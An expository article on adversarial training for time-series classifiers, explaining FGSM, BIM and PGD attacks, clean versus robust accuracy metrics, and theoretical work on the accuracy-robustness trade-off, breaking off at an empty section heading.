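# Adversarial training of time-series classifiers: robustness gained, clean accuracy lost, and how both are measured

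## How adversarial training works and what is traded

Adversarial training teaches a machine-learning classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. During training, a program alters the examples to make the classifier fail, and the classifier learns to classify the altered versions correctly. The method comes from image recognition, where it usually makes a classifier much more resistant to such changes and often makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary images. Researchers have since applied it to time series, which are measurements recorded in order, such as engine noise, heartbeats or electricity use. Anyone who wants to use it there needs to know how much it increases resistance to attack and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary data.

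### Time-series classifiers and adversarial examples

A time series is an ordered list of numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_T)$, where $T$ is its length. A time-series classifier takes a series, returns a probability for each of several classes, and predicts the most probable class. For example, each series in the ItalyPowerDemand dataset holds 24 readings of electrical power demand in Italy, and the classifier must decide whether they come from the winter months (October to March) or the summer months (April to September). The dataset belongs to the UCR archive, the standard public collection of classification problems for series of a single measured quantity. The archive's 2018 version had 128 datasets.

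The classifier is usually a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers called weights, written together as $\theta$. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which is large when the network gives the true class $y$ a low probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of that probability. For a series from winter, the loss is about 0.1 if the network gives winter a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives winter a probability of 0.1.

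An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, illustrate this with a spectrograph of coffee beans, which the UCR archive treats as a time series. Their network correctly classified the beans as Robusta, but after a small perturbation to the spectrograph it classified them as Arabica, which is more expensive. A dishonest seller could use such a change to get past a food-control test.

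The beans are still Robusta, so the correct label for the altered series is still the original one. Everything below depends on the assumption that a small enough change leaves the true class the same. Anyone can check this for a photograph by looking at it, but Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019) point out in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series* that telling classes of time series apart may take considerable expertise, which makes the assumption harder to verify by eye.

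### The perturbation budget

A threat model defines what an attacker knows about the classifier and which changes they may make to the input. The attacks described here are white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge of the network, including its weights. In *GENADA*, Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026) consider this less realistic than an attack without such access. That objection matters little for adversarial training, because whoever trains the network has its weights. Keeping the weights secret also doesn't give full protection. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues altered series to mislead one network, then gave them to a network of a different design, whose accuracy fell by 38.2% or 42.8%, depending on the attack.

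As for the permitted changes, most studies limit the largest change at any single time point. If $\delta$ is the perturbation, the list of numbers that the attacker adds to the series, the limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_t |\delta_t| \le \varepsilon .$$

The quantity on the left is the L∞ norm, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. L∞ is the common starting point, although some other distance measures suit time series better.

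What a given $\varepsilon$ means depends on the scale of the data. Many pipelines first z-normalise each series: they subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation, so that the result has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, describe this step as standard in the field. Suppose that 24 power readings average 1,000 units with a standard deviation of 200. A reading of 1,150 then becomes 0.75. A budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ lets the attacker move it anywhere between 0.65 and 0.85, which on the original scale is between 1,130 and 1,170. In other words, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, up or down, at every one of the 24 points at once. (An attacker who alters the raw readings also alters the mean and standard deviation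 used to normalise them, a complication that matters in deployed systems.)

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ heuristically, following earlier work on images. Later papers have kept this value, including *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series* (Rathore, Basak and colleagues, 2021) and *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification* (Han, 2025). Datasets differ in how easy they are to attack at this value. For one ItalyPowerDemand series that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues examined, neither of their attacks changed the prediction until $\varepsilon$ reached 0.3.

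### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The three standard attacks all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. This gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is a list of $T$ numbers, one for each time point, which give the rate at which the loss would rise if that reading rose. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which looks only at whether each number is positive or negative:

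$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attack raises or lowers each reading by the full budget, depending on whether the gradient at that point is positive or negative. The size of the gradient makes no difference. The attack needs only one gradient computation.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small shifts matter. The model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If every input moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect on the output therefore grows with the number of inputs, even though no input changes by more than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the total shifts by $2.4m$ for a series of 24 points and by $50m$ for one of 500. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that neural networks,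 though nonlinear, behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen.

The argument fits, at least loosely, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues' finding that short time series were harder to attack. ItalyPowerDemand, the shortest in their collection, was the second hardest dataset for both of their attacks. However, their network averages its internal features over time before classifying, so the influence of any one reading tends to shrink as the series grows longer. Length is probably only part of the explanation, since three of the six hardest datasets were simulated, with classes designed to be distinct.

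FGSM takes one large step on the strength of a gradient that may hold only close to the original series. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, proposed the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{(0)} = x, \qquad x^{(k+1)} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big).$$

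Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping moves any reading outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, three upward steps bring the earlier reading of 0.75 to 0.84. A fourth would bring it to 0.87, which clipping reduces to 0.85. Some papers, including *GENADA*, call this procedure iterative FGSM.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update as BIM but starts from $x^{(0)} = x + u$, where $u$ is a random perturbation within the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack for training and testing. Their main reason was an experiment in which they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar losses. From this they conjectured that an attacker who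 uses only gradients will rarely do much better than PGD. This pattern was observed empirically in image networks, and it does not rule out perturbations with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks do not find.

Kurakin and colleagues stress that any of these attacks can fail. An attacked input is any input that the attack has altered, whether or not the classifier misclassifies it.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues used FGSM and BIM to attack ResNet, a deep convolutional network that was among the most accurate time-series classifiers of the time. Averaged over the 85 datasets in the 2015 release of the UCR archive, FGSM reduced its accuracy by 43.2% and BIM by 56.89%. On FordA, where the task is to detect a fault from 500 measurements of engine noise, BIM's extra steps mattered even more at large perturbation budgets, where BIM brought accuracy almost to zero and FGSM became less effective.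 The researchers mentioned adversarial training as a possible remedy but did not try it. FGSM, BIM and PGD have been the usual baseline attacks for time series since then, and Baronov and colleagues compared their own attack with the gradient-based ones in 2026.

### The min-max objective and a single training step

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on the data as they are. Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as a search for weights that make the average loss small after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

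$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over pairs of a series and its label. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. If the inner maximum is small for a series, the loss stays low under every perturbation within the budget. In practice, nobody can compute that maximum exactly for a large network. PGD is a demanding test, but it finds a high loss that may not be the highest, so passing it doesn't prove that a network is robust to every perturbation within the budget.

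A training step runs as follows. The program draws a batch of, say, 32 series with their labels. It holds the weights fixed and attacks each series, for instance with ten steps of PGD, which takes ten gradient computations with respect to the input. It then feeds the attacked series to the network and computes the loss against the original, correct labels. Finally it computes one more gradient, this time with respect to the weights, and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

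$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{32} \sum_{i=1}^{32} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x_i + \delta_i, y_i),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The next batch faces an attack on the updated network.

The perturbation $\delta_i$ depends on the weights, but the update ignores that dependence, so it is not obvious that the update works. Mądry and colleagues appeal to Danskin's theorem, which implies that the gradient at the worst-case point gives a descent direction for the whole objective if the functions are smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for real networks, but the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, which they take as evidence that the update works well enough.

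With ten attack steps per weight update, adversarial training needs eleven gradient computations where ordinary training needs one. Han, who used 40 attack steps, reports that adversarial training took about 22 times as long as normal training for one network and 38 times as long for another.

Adding random noise to the training data takes less computation than adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. Their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and networks trained on two kinds of random noise with the same maximum size as the FGSM perturbations misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Random shifts mostly cancel one another out, so they seldom move an input in a direction to which the network is vulnerable.

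Adversarial training also requires a network with more capacity. The network has to predict the same class throughout the box of permitted perturbations around each example, and separating boxes takes a more complicated boundary than separating points. Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although the same networks reached good accuracy with normal training.

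### Different procedures under the same name

Published studies use "adversarial training" for procedures that differ in what the network trains on and in the weights it starts from, and these differences directly affect clean accuracy.

Mądry and colleagues trained their network only on attacked images. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, it classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after normal training. It classified 45.8% correctly under a 20-step PGD attack.

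Goodfellow and colleagues had instead trained on a mix, with a loss that gives weight to both versions of each example:

$$\tilde{L} = \alpha\, L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, L(\theta, x', y),$$

where $x'$ is the FGSM example and $\alpha$, here a mixing weight, was 0.5. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on unaltered digits fell as well, from 0.94% to 0.84%, so this early experiment found no loss of clean accuracy at all. It tested the network against the same one-step attack that had trained it, however, and Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on FGSM with a large budget can have no resistance to PGD. Han's time-series experiments also use a mix, with PGD in place of FGSM. A related method, TRADES, makes the balance between clean accuracy and stability an explicit setting.

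Adversarial fine-tuning starts from a normally trained network. Fink and colleagues fine-tuned a classifier that helps to align equipment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and they report, without giving numbers, that this gave better clean and robust accuracy than full adversarial training. Fine-tuning can also use a mix of original and attacked series, as Rathore and colleagues did.

Adversarial training methods also differ in when they compute the attacks. Goodfellow, Mądry and Fink and their colleagues all recomputed them during training, so that each attack exploited the network's current weaknesses. Rathore and colleagues computed one FGSM example for each training series in advance, using the original network, and reused it throughout. This saves a great deal of time, but the attacks become less effective as the network changes, and it may learn very little from them. The CIFAR10 results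 of Mądry and colleagues give an idea of how much less effective. Their adversarially trained network was 50.0% accurate under 7-step PGD attacks computed on itself, and 86.0% accurate under the same kind of attack computed on a normally trained copy.

Some of the time-series results look consistent with this. On the Meat dataset, after training, the network of Rathore and colleagues was 98.3% accurate under FGSM but only 6.7% accurate under BIM. On ECG5000, a heartbeat dataset, it was 92.1% accurate under FGSM and 88% under BIM, so the low-compute method does not always fail so visibly. However, Rathore and colleagues describe using the original network to generate the attacked samples in all of these experiments. If that includes the test samples, the higher figures may partly reflect attacks aimed at a different network from the one being tested.

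### Measuring the trade

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test series that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of all test series that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct classifications that the attack makes wrong. An invented test set of 200 series shows how the three measures relate.

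| | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on unaltered series | 180 | 170 |
| Correct under attack | 40 | 120 |
| Clean accuracy | 90% | 85% |
| Robust accuracy | 20% | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 140 of 180, or 77.8% | 50 of 170, or 29.4% |

The loss in clean accuracy is the normally trained model's clean accuracy minus the adversarially trained model's, here 5 percentage points. It is negative when adversarial training raises clean accuracy. Robust accuracy rises by 40 points. The attack success rate falls by more than 48 points, but this larger figure does not mean a larger benefit, because it is calculated from the same 200 series with a different denominator for each model.

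The calculation assumes that an attack never turns a wrong prediction into a correct one. This can happen when the attacker pushes a series away from the class the model predicts and that prediction was already wrong. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues computed their attacks without the test labels, so their procedure allowed it.

Papers define attack success differently. Karim and colleagues, like the table, count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original series correctly, which excludes the model's ordinary mistakes. They also considered counting every changed prediction, which needs no labels, but judged this too optimistic because it favors sensitive classifiers that go wrong after very minor alterations. For attacks that add one fixed perturbation to every series, Rathore and colleagues define success as the share of all series that the model gets wrong afterwards. By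 that definition, the two models in the example would score 80% and 40%. For attacks that aim at a particular wrong class, Rathore and colleagues instead divide by the number of possible pairings of a series with a wrong class.

The definition of robust accuracy also varies. Fink and colleagues define it as the share of series whose prediction the attack fails to change, whether or not that prediction was correct. In the example, the normally trained model misclassifies 20 unaltered series. If the attack changed none of those predictions, the model's robust accuracy under this definition would be 30% instead of 20%. The adversarially trained model's would likewise be 75% instead of 60%. All these figures are upper estimates, because a stronger attack might find perturbations that this one missed.

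Whether gaining 40 points of robust accuracy is worth losing 5 points of clean accuracy depends on how often attacks occur. If a fraction $p$ of incoming series is under attack, the normally trained model has an overall accuracy of $0.90(1-p) + 0.20p$ and the adversarially trained one $0.85(1-p) + 0.60p$. The two are equal at $p = 1/9$. Below that, the normally trained model makes fewer mistakes, so it is the better choice if all errors are equally serious. A user might still prefer the robust model for another reason, such as a few attacked cases in which an error would be very harmful.

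## What theory says about the clean-accuracy cost

Adversarial training so often lowers the clean accuracy of image classifiers that researchers have asked whether any training method could avoid the loss. Some have constructed classification problems in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Others have proved that such a classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, and they attribute the loss to small training sets or current training methods. Researchers developed nearly all of these arguments with images in mind, and time series meet only some of the assumptions.

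### One reliable feature and many weak ones

The best-known argument that the cost can be unavoidable comes from Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their invented problem has two equally likely classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has one reliable feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

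The weak features are independent normal variables with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Suppose $d = 100$, $\eta = 0.3$ and $p = 0.95$. The sign of a single weak feature matches the class only 62% of the time, but the average of all 100 has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{100} = 0.1$, so its mean lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that predicts the sign of the average is right with probability $\Phi(3)$, or 99.87%, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

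If an attacker shifts every feature by 0.6 against the true class, the average moves from 0.3 to −0.3, where positive values favor the true class, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(-3)$, or 0.13%. The reliable feature moves from 1 to 0.4, so its sign doesn't change. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

| Classifier | No attack | Shift of 0.1 | Shift of 0.6 |
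|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 100 weak features | 99.87% | 97.7% | 0.13% |
| Reliable feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

Whether there is a trade-off depends on the budget. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ (middle column), the average is still more accurate under attack than the reliable feature, so there is no trade-off. The reliable feature becomes the better choice only when the budget reaches about 0.14. With more and weaker features, this happens at a smaller budget. Averaging 500 features with a mean of 0.134 again gives 99.87% clean accuracy, but a shift of 0.1 then reduces it to about 78%.

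Tsipras and colleagues prove that no cleverer rule escapes the conflict at large budgets. If a classifier has clean accuracy of at least $1 - \delta$, its robust accuracy at $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

To see why, consider an input whose reliable feature points to class +1 while its weak features look like those of class −1. Without an attacker, 5% of class −1 inputs look like this, because their reliable feature is wrong. When an attacker reverses the weak features, 95% of class +1 inputs look like this, because their reliable feature is right. The classifier must treat these identical-looking inputs the same way, so each percentage point of clean error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. More training data cannot raise this limit, which holds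 even when the distribution is known exactly.

The theory assumes that the weak features are independent, but time points in a series usually aren't. Electricity demand might differ slightly between winter and summer at every hour, and a classifier could pool the 24 small differences, but demand at 3 p.m. resembles demand at 2 p.m. Suppose that the noise at adjacent points has a correlation of 0.9, and that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. The average of 100 points then varies about as much as the average of six independent ones, and a classifier that uses it has a clean accuracy of 76.5%, compared with 99.87% if the noise were independent. The reliable feature is now more accurate even without an attacker, so relying on it for robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy.

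Correlation does not always remove the conflict. If the classes differ in a rapid up-and-down pattern while the noise drifts slowly, a classifier can cancel most of the noise by subtracting neighbouring readings, then use the tiny differences that remain to classify very accurately. An attacker with a budget of $2\eta$ can still reverse those differences, and the bound still applies because it requires only that the attacker can make one class's weak features look like the other's. Z-normalisation makes differences in shape more relevant because it removes any uniform rise or fall across a whole series. The conflict therefore depends on whether a classifier gets its accuracy from differences that the budget can reverse. It also depends on what else the series contain, since some may have no feature that is both reliable and out of the attacker's reach. The robust alternative's accuracy could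 then be well below 95%.

### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors that a classifier makes under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}} .$$

Natural error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}$, is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. Boundary error, $\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$, is the share that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where a permitted perturbation can push them across. In the invented test set of 200 series above, if the attack finds every successful perturbation, the normally trained model has 10% natural and 70% boundary error, and the adversarially trained one has 15% and 25%. Adversarial training thus adds 5 points to one part and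 removes 45 from the other. (The TRADES loss has a separate term for each part.)

The equation holds for every classifier, but it does not imply that one error must rise when the other falls. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with an example in which the input is a single number between 0 and 1 and the two classes alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible natural error, makes no natural errors here, but an attacker can move every input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts the same class has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

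The example contains no noise. Accuracy and robustness conflict because the stripes are only as wide as the perturbation budget. If they were ten times as wide, only about a fifth of the inputs would be close enough to a boundary for a perturbation to move them across it, and the accurate classifier would also be the more robust one.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, turn this intuition about small budgets into a general bound for two-class problems. They compare the robust classifier with the Bayes classifier using the Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point of one set to the nearest point of the other. This distance is at most of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or of order $\varepsilon$ if the Bayes classifier is regular enough. The bound applies to a fixed problem, so Zhang's stripes,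 which narrow along with the budget, do not contradict it. The bound limits how far the boundary moves, but the loss in clean accuracy also depends on how many series lie in the region the boundary crosses.

The bound also assumes that the learner can choose from a very rich set of classifiers. With a restricted set, the loss of clean accuracy can persist. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves this for linear transformers, a simplified form of the networks behind language models, on classes that follow normal distributions. Even with infinite data, adversarial training leaves their clean error a fixed amount above the best achievable, except in one special case. The deep networks that researchers use for time series are much more flexible, so restricted capacity is a less likely explanation for their loss of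 clean accuracy, though it may still affect small networks.

### Classes that lie far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that the trade-off is not inherent. They proved that if any two possible members of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, some classifier has both 100% clean accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against attacks with a budget smaller than $r$. This classifier assigns each input to the class whose nearest possible member is closest. If an attacker moves a series from class A by less than $r$, the altered series is still less than $r$ from class A and more than $r$ from every other class, so the prediction stays correct.

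Tsipras's problem does not satisfy this condition, because normal distributions extend indefinitely and so overlap, and the reliable feature sometimes has the wrong sign. Yang and colleagues argue that real images do satisfy it. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart in the L∞ norm, and the usual budget of 0.031 requires a distance of only 0.062. Across four image datasets, the smallest distance was at least three times the budget after they excluded a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

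This evidence is weaker than it looks. Two inputs are far apart in the L∞ norm if they differ substantially in even one coordinate, and long, noisy inputs nearly always do. In the worked example with 100 weak features, the chance that two inputs from opposite classes lie within 1.2 of each other on every weak feature is about $10^{-25}$. Any dataset small enough to collect would therefore appear separated at $\varepsilon = 0.6$, although no classifier for this problem is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that distances in a sample do not establish distances in the whole distribution, but their conclusion about real images relies on that inference.

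Failing the test is more informative than passing it, and some datasets fail. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) found that five of 13 datasets contained examples with very similar features but different labels.

For time series, the most direct measurements come from Belkhouja and Doppa (2022), in *Adversarial Framework with Certified Robustness for Time-Series Domain via Statistical Features*. In Chlorine Concentration, which has three classes and 166 readings per series, they found series of different classes within 0.3 of each other in the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared differences. The largest difference at any one point cannot exceed that total, so Yang's guarantee fails for budgets of 0.15 and above. It may well fail at 0.1 too: a total of 0.3 spread evenly over 166 readings amounts to only 0.02 at each. In HAPT,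 a dataset of human movements, many pairs from different classes were less than 1.5 apart in the L∞ norm, which reveals little about a budget of 0.1. Belkhouja and Doppa report similar findings for most of their other datasets, but they do not give the distances. (Such close pairs also cast doubt on whether an attacked series keeps its original class.)

Other figures are less direct. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) reports that the smallest L∞ distance between classes in HAR, an activity-recognition dataset, is 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost the same as the 0.27 it reports for CIFAR-10. However, each HAR example consists of 561 features computed from motion sensors, and an attacker who alters the raw readings could change many of those features at once. In *Uncertainty-DTW for Time Series and Sequences* (2022), a classifier that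 copies the label of the nearest training series in Euclidean distance averaged 71.2% accuracy on the UCR archive, with a standard deviation of 17.5 points. The nearest neighbour therefore belonged to another class for more than a quarter of test series on average. This suggests that classes often interleave, to a degree that varies greatly between datasets, but this result does not measure the L∞ gaps between them.

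Even when classes are well separated, a robust classifier still has to be found. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) gives an explicit construction for any finite, separated dataset, using a two-layer network with one hidden unit per example. Each unit computes the distance from the input to its example. The network classifies every stored example correctly under any perturbation within the budget, but this guarantee does not extend to new examples.

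*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that there is a family of problems for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists, but any learning algorithm achieves less than 51% robust accuracy on average over the family. A simple algorithm can still learn a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on these problems. This is because the label is easy to read from one fragile feature, while the training sample does not reveal the rule by which the robust features determine it.

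### Too few training series

Image experiments suggest that much of the difficulty comes from learning from limited data. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues classified 99.8% of unaltered training images correctly but only 83.5% of test images. With normal training, test accuracy was 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 points lower on test images than on training images. They also added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and usually helps it to generalise. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, this raised the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left robust accuracy roughly unchanged.

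Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robust accuracy can require many more examples than clean accuracy does. In their model, two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means, and the noise is low enough for a single training example to give 99% clean accuracy. To reach 99% robust accuracy, a learner needs a number of examples that grows in proportion to

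$$\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d},$$

where $d$ is the number of features. With fewer than about this many, up to a factor of $\log d$, every learning algorithm does little better under attack than guessing. Doubling the budget quadruples the requirement, and going from 24 readings to 500 multiplies it by about 4.6. The theorem leaves the constants open, so it cannot tell anyone how many series a particular dataset needs. It also assumes independent features, and correlated readings carry less separate information than their number suggests.

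The form of the data also matters. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is either +1 or −1. Rounding each altered feature to the nearer value undoes a small attack, and a single training example is again enough. A record of an appliance switching on and off might fit this model, but a heartbeat or engine recording would not.

Schmidt's result explains why robust accuracy may be disappointing, but not why clean accuracy falls. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) tried to explain that fall in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*. They constructed a problem in which the best possible predictor is both accurate and robust, yet adversarial training does worse than normal training on a small sample. The true function is a staircase with a flat step around each whole number. Nearly all inputs are whole numbers, and at those points the staircase coincides with a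 straight line. Normal training on 40 examples finds the line, which is slightly wrong but works well for nearly all inputs. Adversarial training must also fit the flat step around each training example, so it produces an irregular staircase that does badly at whole numbers missing from the sample. With 25,000 examples, every step is represented and adversarial training gives the better predictor. On CIFAR-10, the loss in clean accuracy also shrank as the training set grew, but it did not disappear.

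In a follow-up, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, worked out exactly when correct extra examples do harm in linear regression. A small case shows the mechanism. Suppose that an output equals the first of two inputs, so the true weights are $(1, 0)$, and that the original training data contain no information about either weight. A learner that prefers small weights chooses $(0, 0)$. An extra example with both inputs equal to 1 has the correct output 1. The smallest weights that fit it are $(0.5, 0.5)$, which are closer to the truth for the first input and further from it for the second. If $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the average squares of the two inputs, the expected squared error changes from

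$$\lambda_1 \quad \text{to} \quad \tfrac14 \lambda_1 + \tfrac14 \lambda_2 ,$$

which is an increase whenever $\lambda_2 > 3\lambda_1$. With equal variation in both inputs, the extra example halves the error. With ten times as much variation in the second input, it nearly triples it.

More generally, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra examples of this kind never raise clean error if all input features are uncorrelated and vary equally. Time series clearly violate this condition. Slow trends usually account for most of their variation, so a learner that fits small local perturbations at the expense of the overall shape can make large errors. Violating the condition does not guarantee harm, however. Extra examples are also safe if, together with the originals, they cover every direction in which inputs can vary. Some UCR training sets contain only 16 series, which cover at most 16 directions,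 however long each series is. The proof concerns linear regression without noise, so for neural networks on time series it indicates a mechanism to look for but does not predict the size of the loss.

Whether more data would help depends on how large the perturbations are. Raghunathan and colleagues describe work by Min and colleagues, who found that adversarial training reduces clean accuracy even with infinite data if perturbations are large enough to change the true answer. With smaller perturbations, the reduction first grows and then falls to zero as the training set gets larger.

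Unlabelled data can make up for some of the missing examples. In robust self-training, a normally trained model labels additional inputs, and a second model then trains adversarially on both the original and the newly labelled data. With 500,000 unlabelled images, this method reached 91.8% clean accuracy and 58.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is 4.5 and 12.7 points higher than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. A hospital or factory may have many unlabelled recordings, but the standard UCR training sets do not include any.

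### When attacked series act as extra data

Adversarial training can also raise clean accuracy when the training set is small. An attacked series with its original label is an extra training example that helps the classifier learn to ignore a change that should not matter. Tsipras and colleagues describe a popular view of adversarial training as the "ultimate" form of data augmentation, the practice of enlarging a training set with altered copies. On this view, it should raise clean accuracy. In their experiments, it did so with small samples of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and the benefit was smaller for other images. As they added training data, the benefit shrank, and the adversarially trained networks eventually became less accurate on clean data than the normally trained ones.

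Raghunathan and colleagues got the same benefit when they flattened their staircase until the true function was a horizontal line. The robust predictor is then also the simplest, and adversarial training makes the fitted predictor less sensitive to noise in the training outputs. Adversarial training did better than normal training at every sample size. It also gave lower clean error on MNIST, and the advantage was largest on the smallest samples. Unlike Tsipras and colleagues, they found no loss of clean accuracy on the full dataset, and they attribute the difference to a different initialisation of the network.

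Whether clean accuracy rises or falls therefore depends on more than the size of the training set. With few examples, adversarial training helps if stable predictions require a simpler rule and hurts if they require a more complicated one. If two classes of series differ in overall shape, ignoring small fluctuations should make them easier to learn, and 16 training series might be enough to show a benefit. If the classes differ in a faint, rapid oscillation, adversarial training would suppress the information the classifier needs. On this account, clean accuracy should rise on some datasets and fall on others in a collection as varied as the UCR archive.

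### Recent attempts to reduce the trade-off in image networks

Several recent papers attribute the loss of clean accuracy to how adversarial training handles difficult examples. All the results below concern images. In *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note that methods without additional data still typically lose more than 10% of clean accuracy. They question the requirement that an attacked image share a class with its original. Their network has a second, "dummy" version of every class, to which it can assign attacked images. A final step then converts each dummy class back into the real one. They report gains in both clean and robust accuracy. A white-box attacker would also know about the final step, so the relevant test is an attack on the converted prediction.

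Wang and Liu (2025) found in *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* that, after adversarial training, attacks changed a network's raw outputs less for images on which they succeeded than for images on which they failed. The researchers infer that training makes the outputs for difficult images too stable, which leaves the decision boundary in the wrong place. Their method instead encourages the outputs to change steadily as the perturbation grows.

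Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, tested the role of images near the boundary more directly. They selected training images that an attack could cause to be misclassified with a tenth of the normal budget, and weakened the perturbations applied to those images during training. Robust accuracy hardly changed, and clean accuracy improved. Weakening the perturbations on all the other images greatly reduced robustness.

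If this result also held for time series, adversarial training could avoid part of its loss of clean accuracy while keeping almost all of its robustness. But the three methods were developed on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, which each have tens of thousands of training images. A training set of 16 series may contain only one or two near the boundary, or none.

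## Experiments across many datasets of the UCR archive

The effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy should vary between datasets if it depends on how the classes differ and how many training series there are. The UCR archive is well suited to testing this because it includes food spectra, bone outlines, hand gestures, heartbeats and records of household appliances. Researchers who have tried adversarial training on many of its datasets agree that it usually raises accuracy under attack. There is less evidence about clean accuracy, which several of them reported only as an average or not at all.

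### The average loss of clean accuracy

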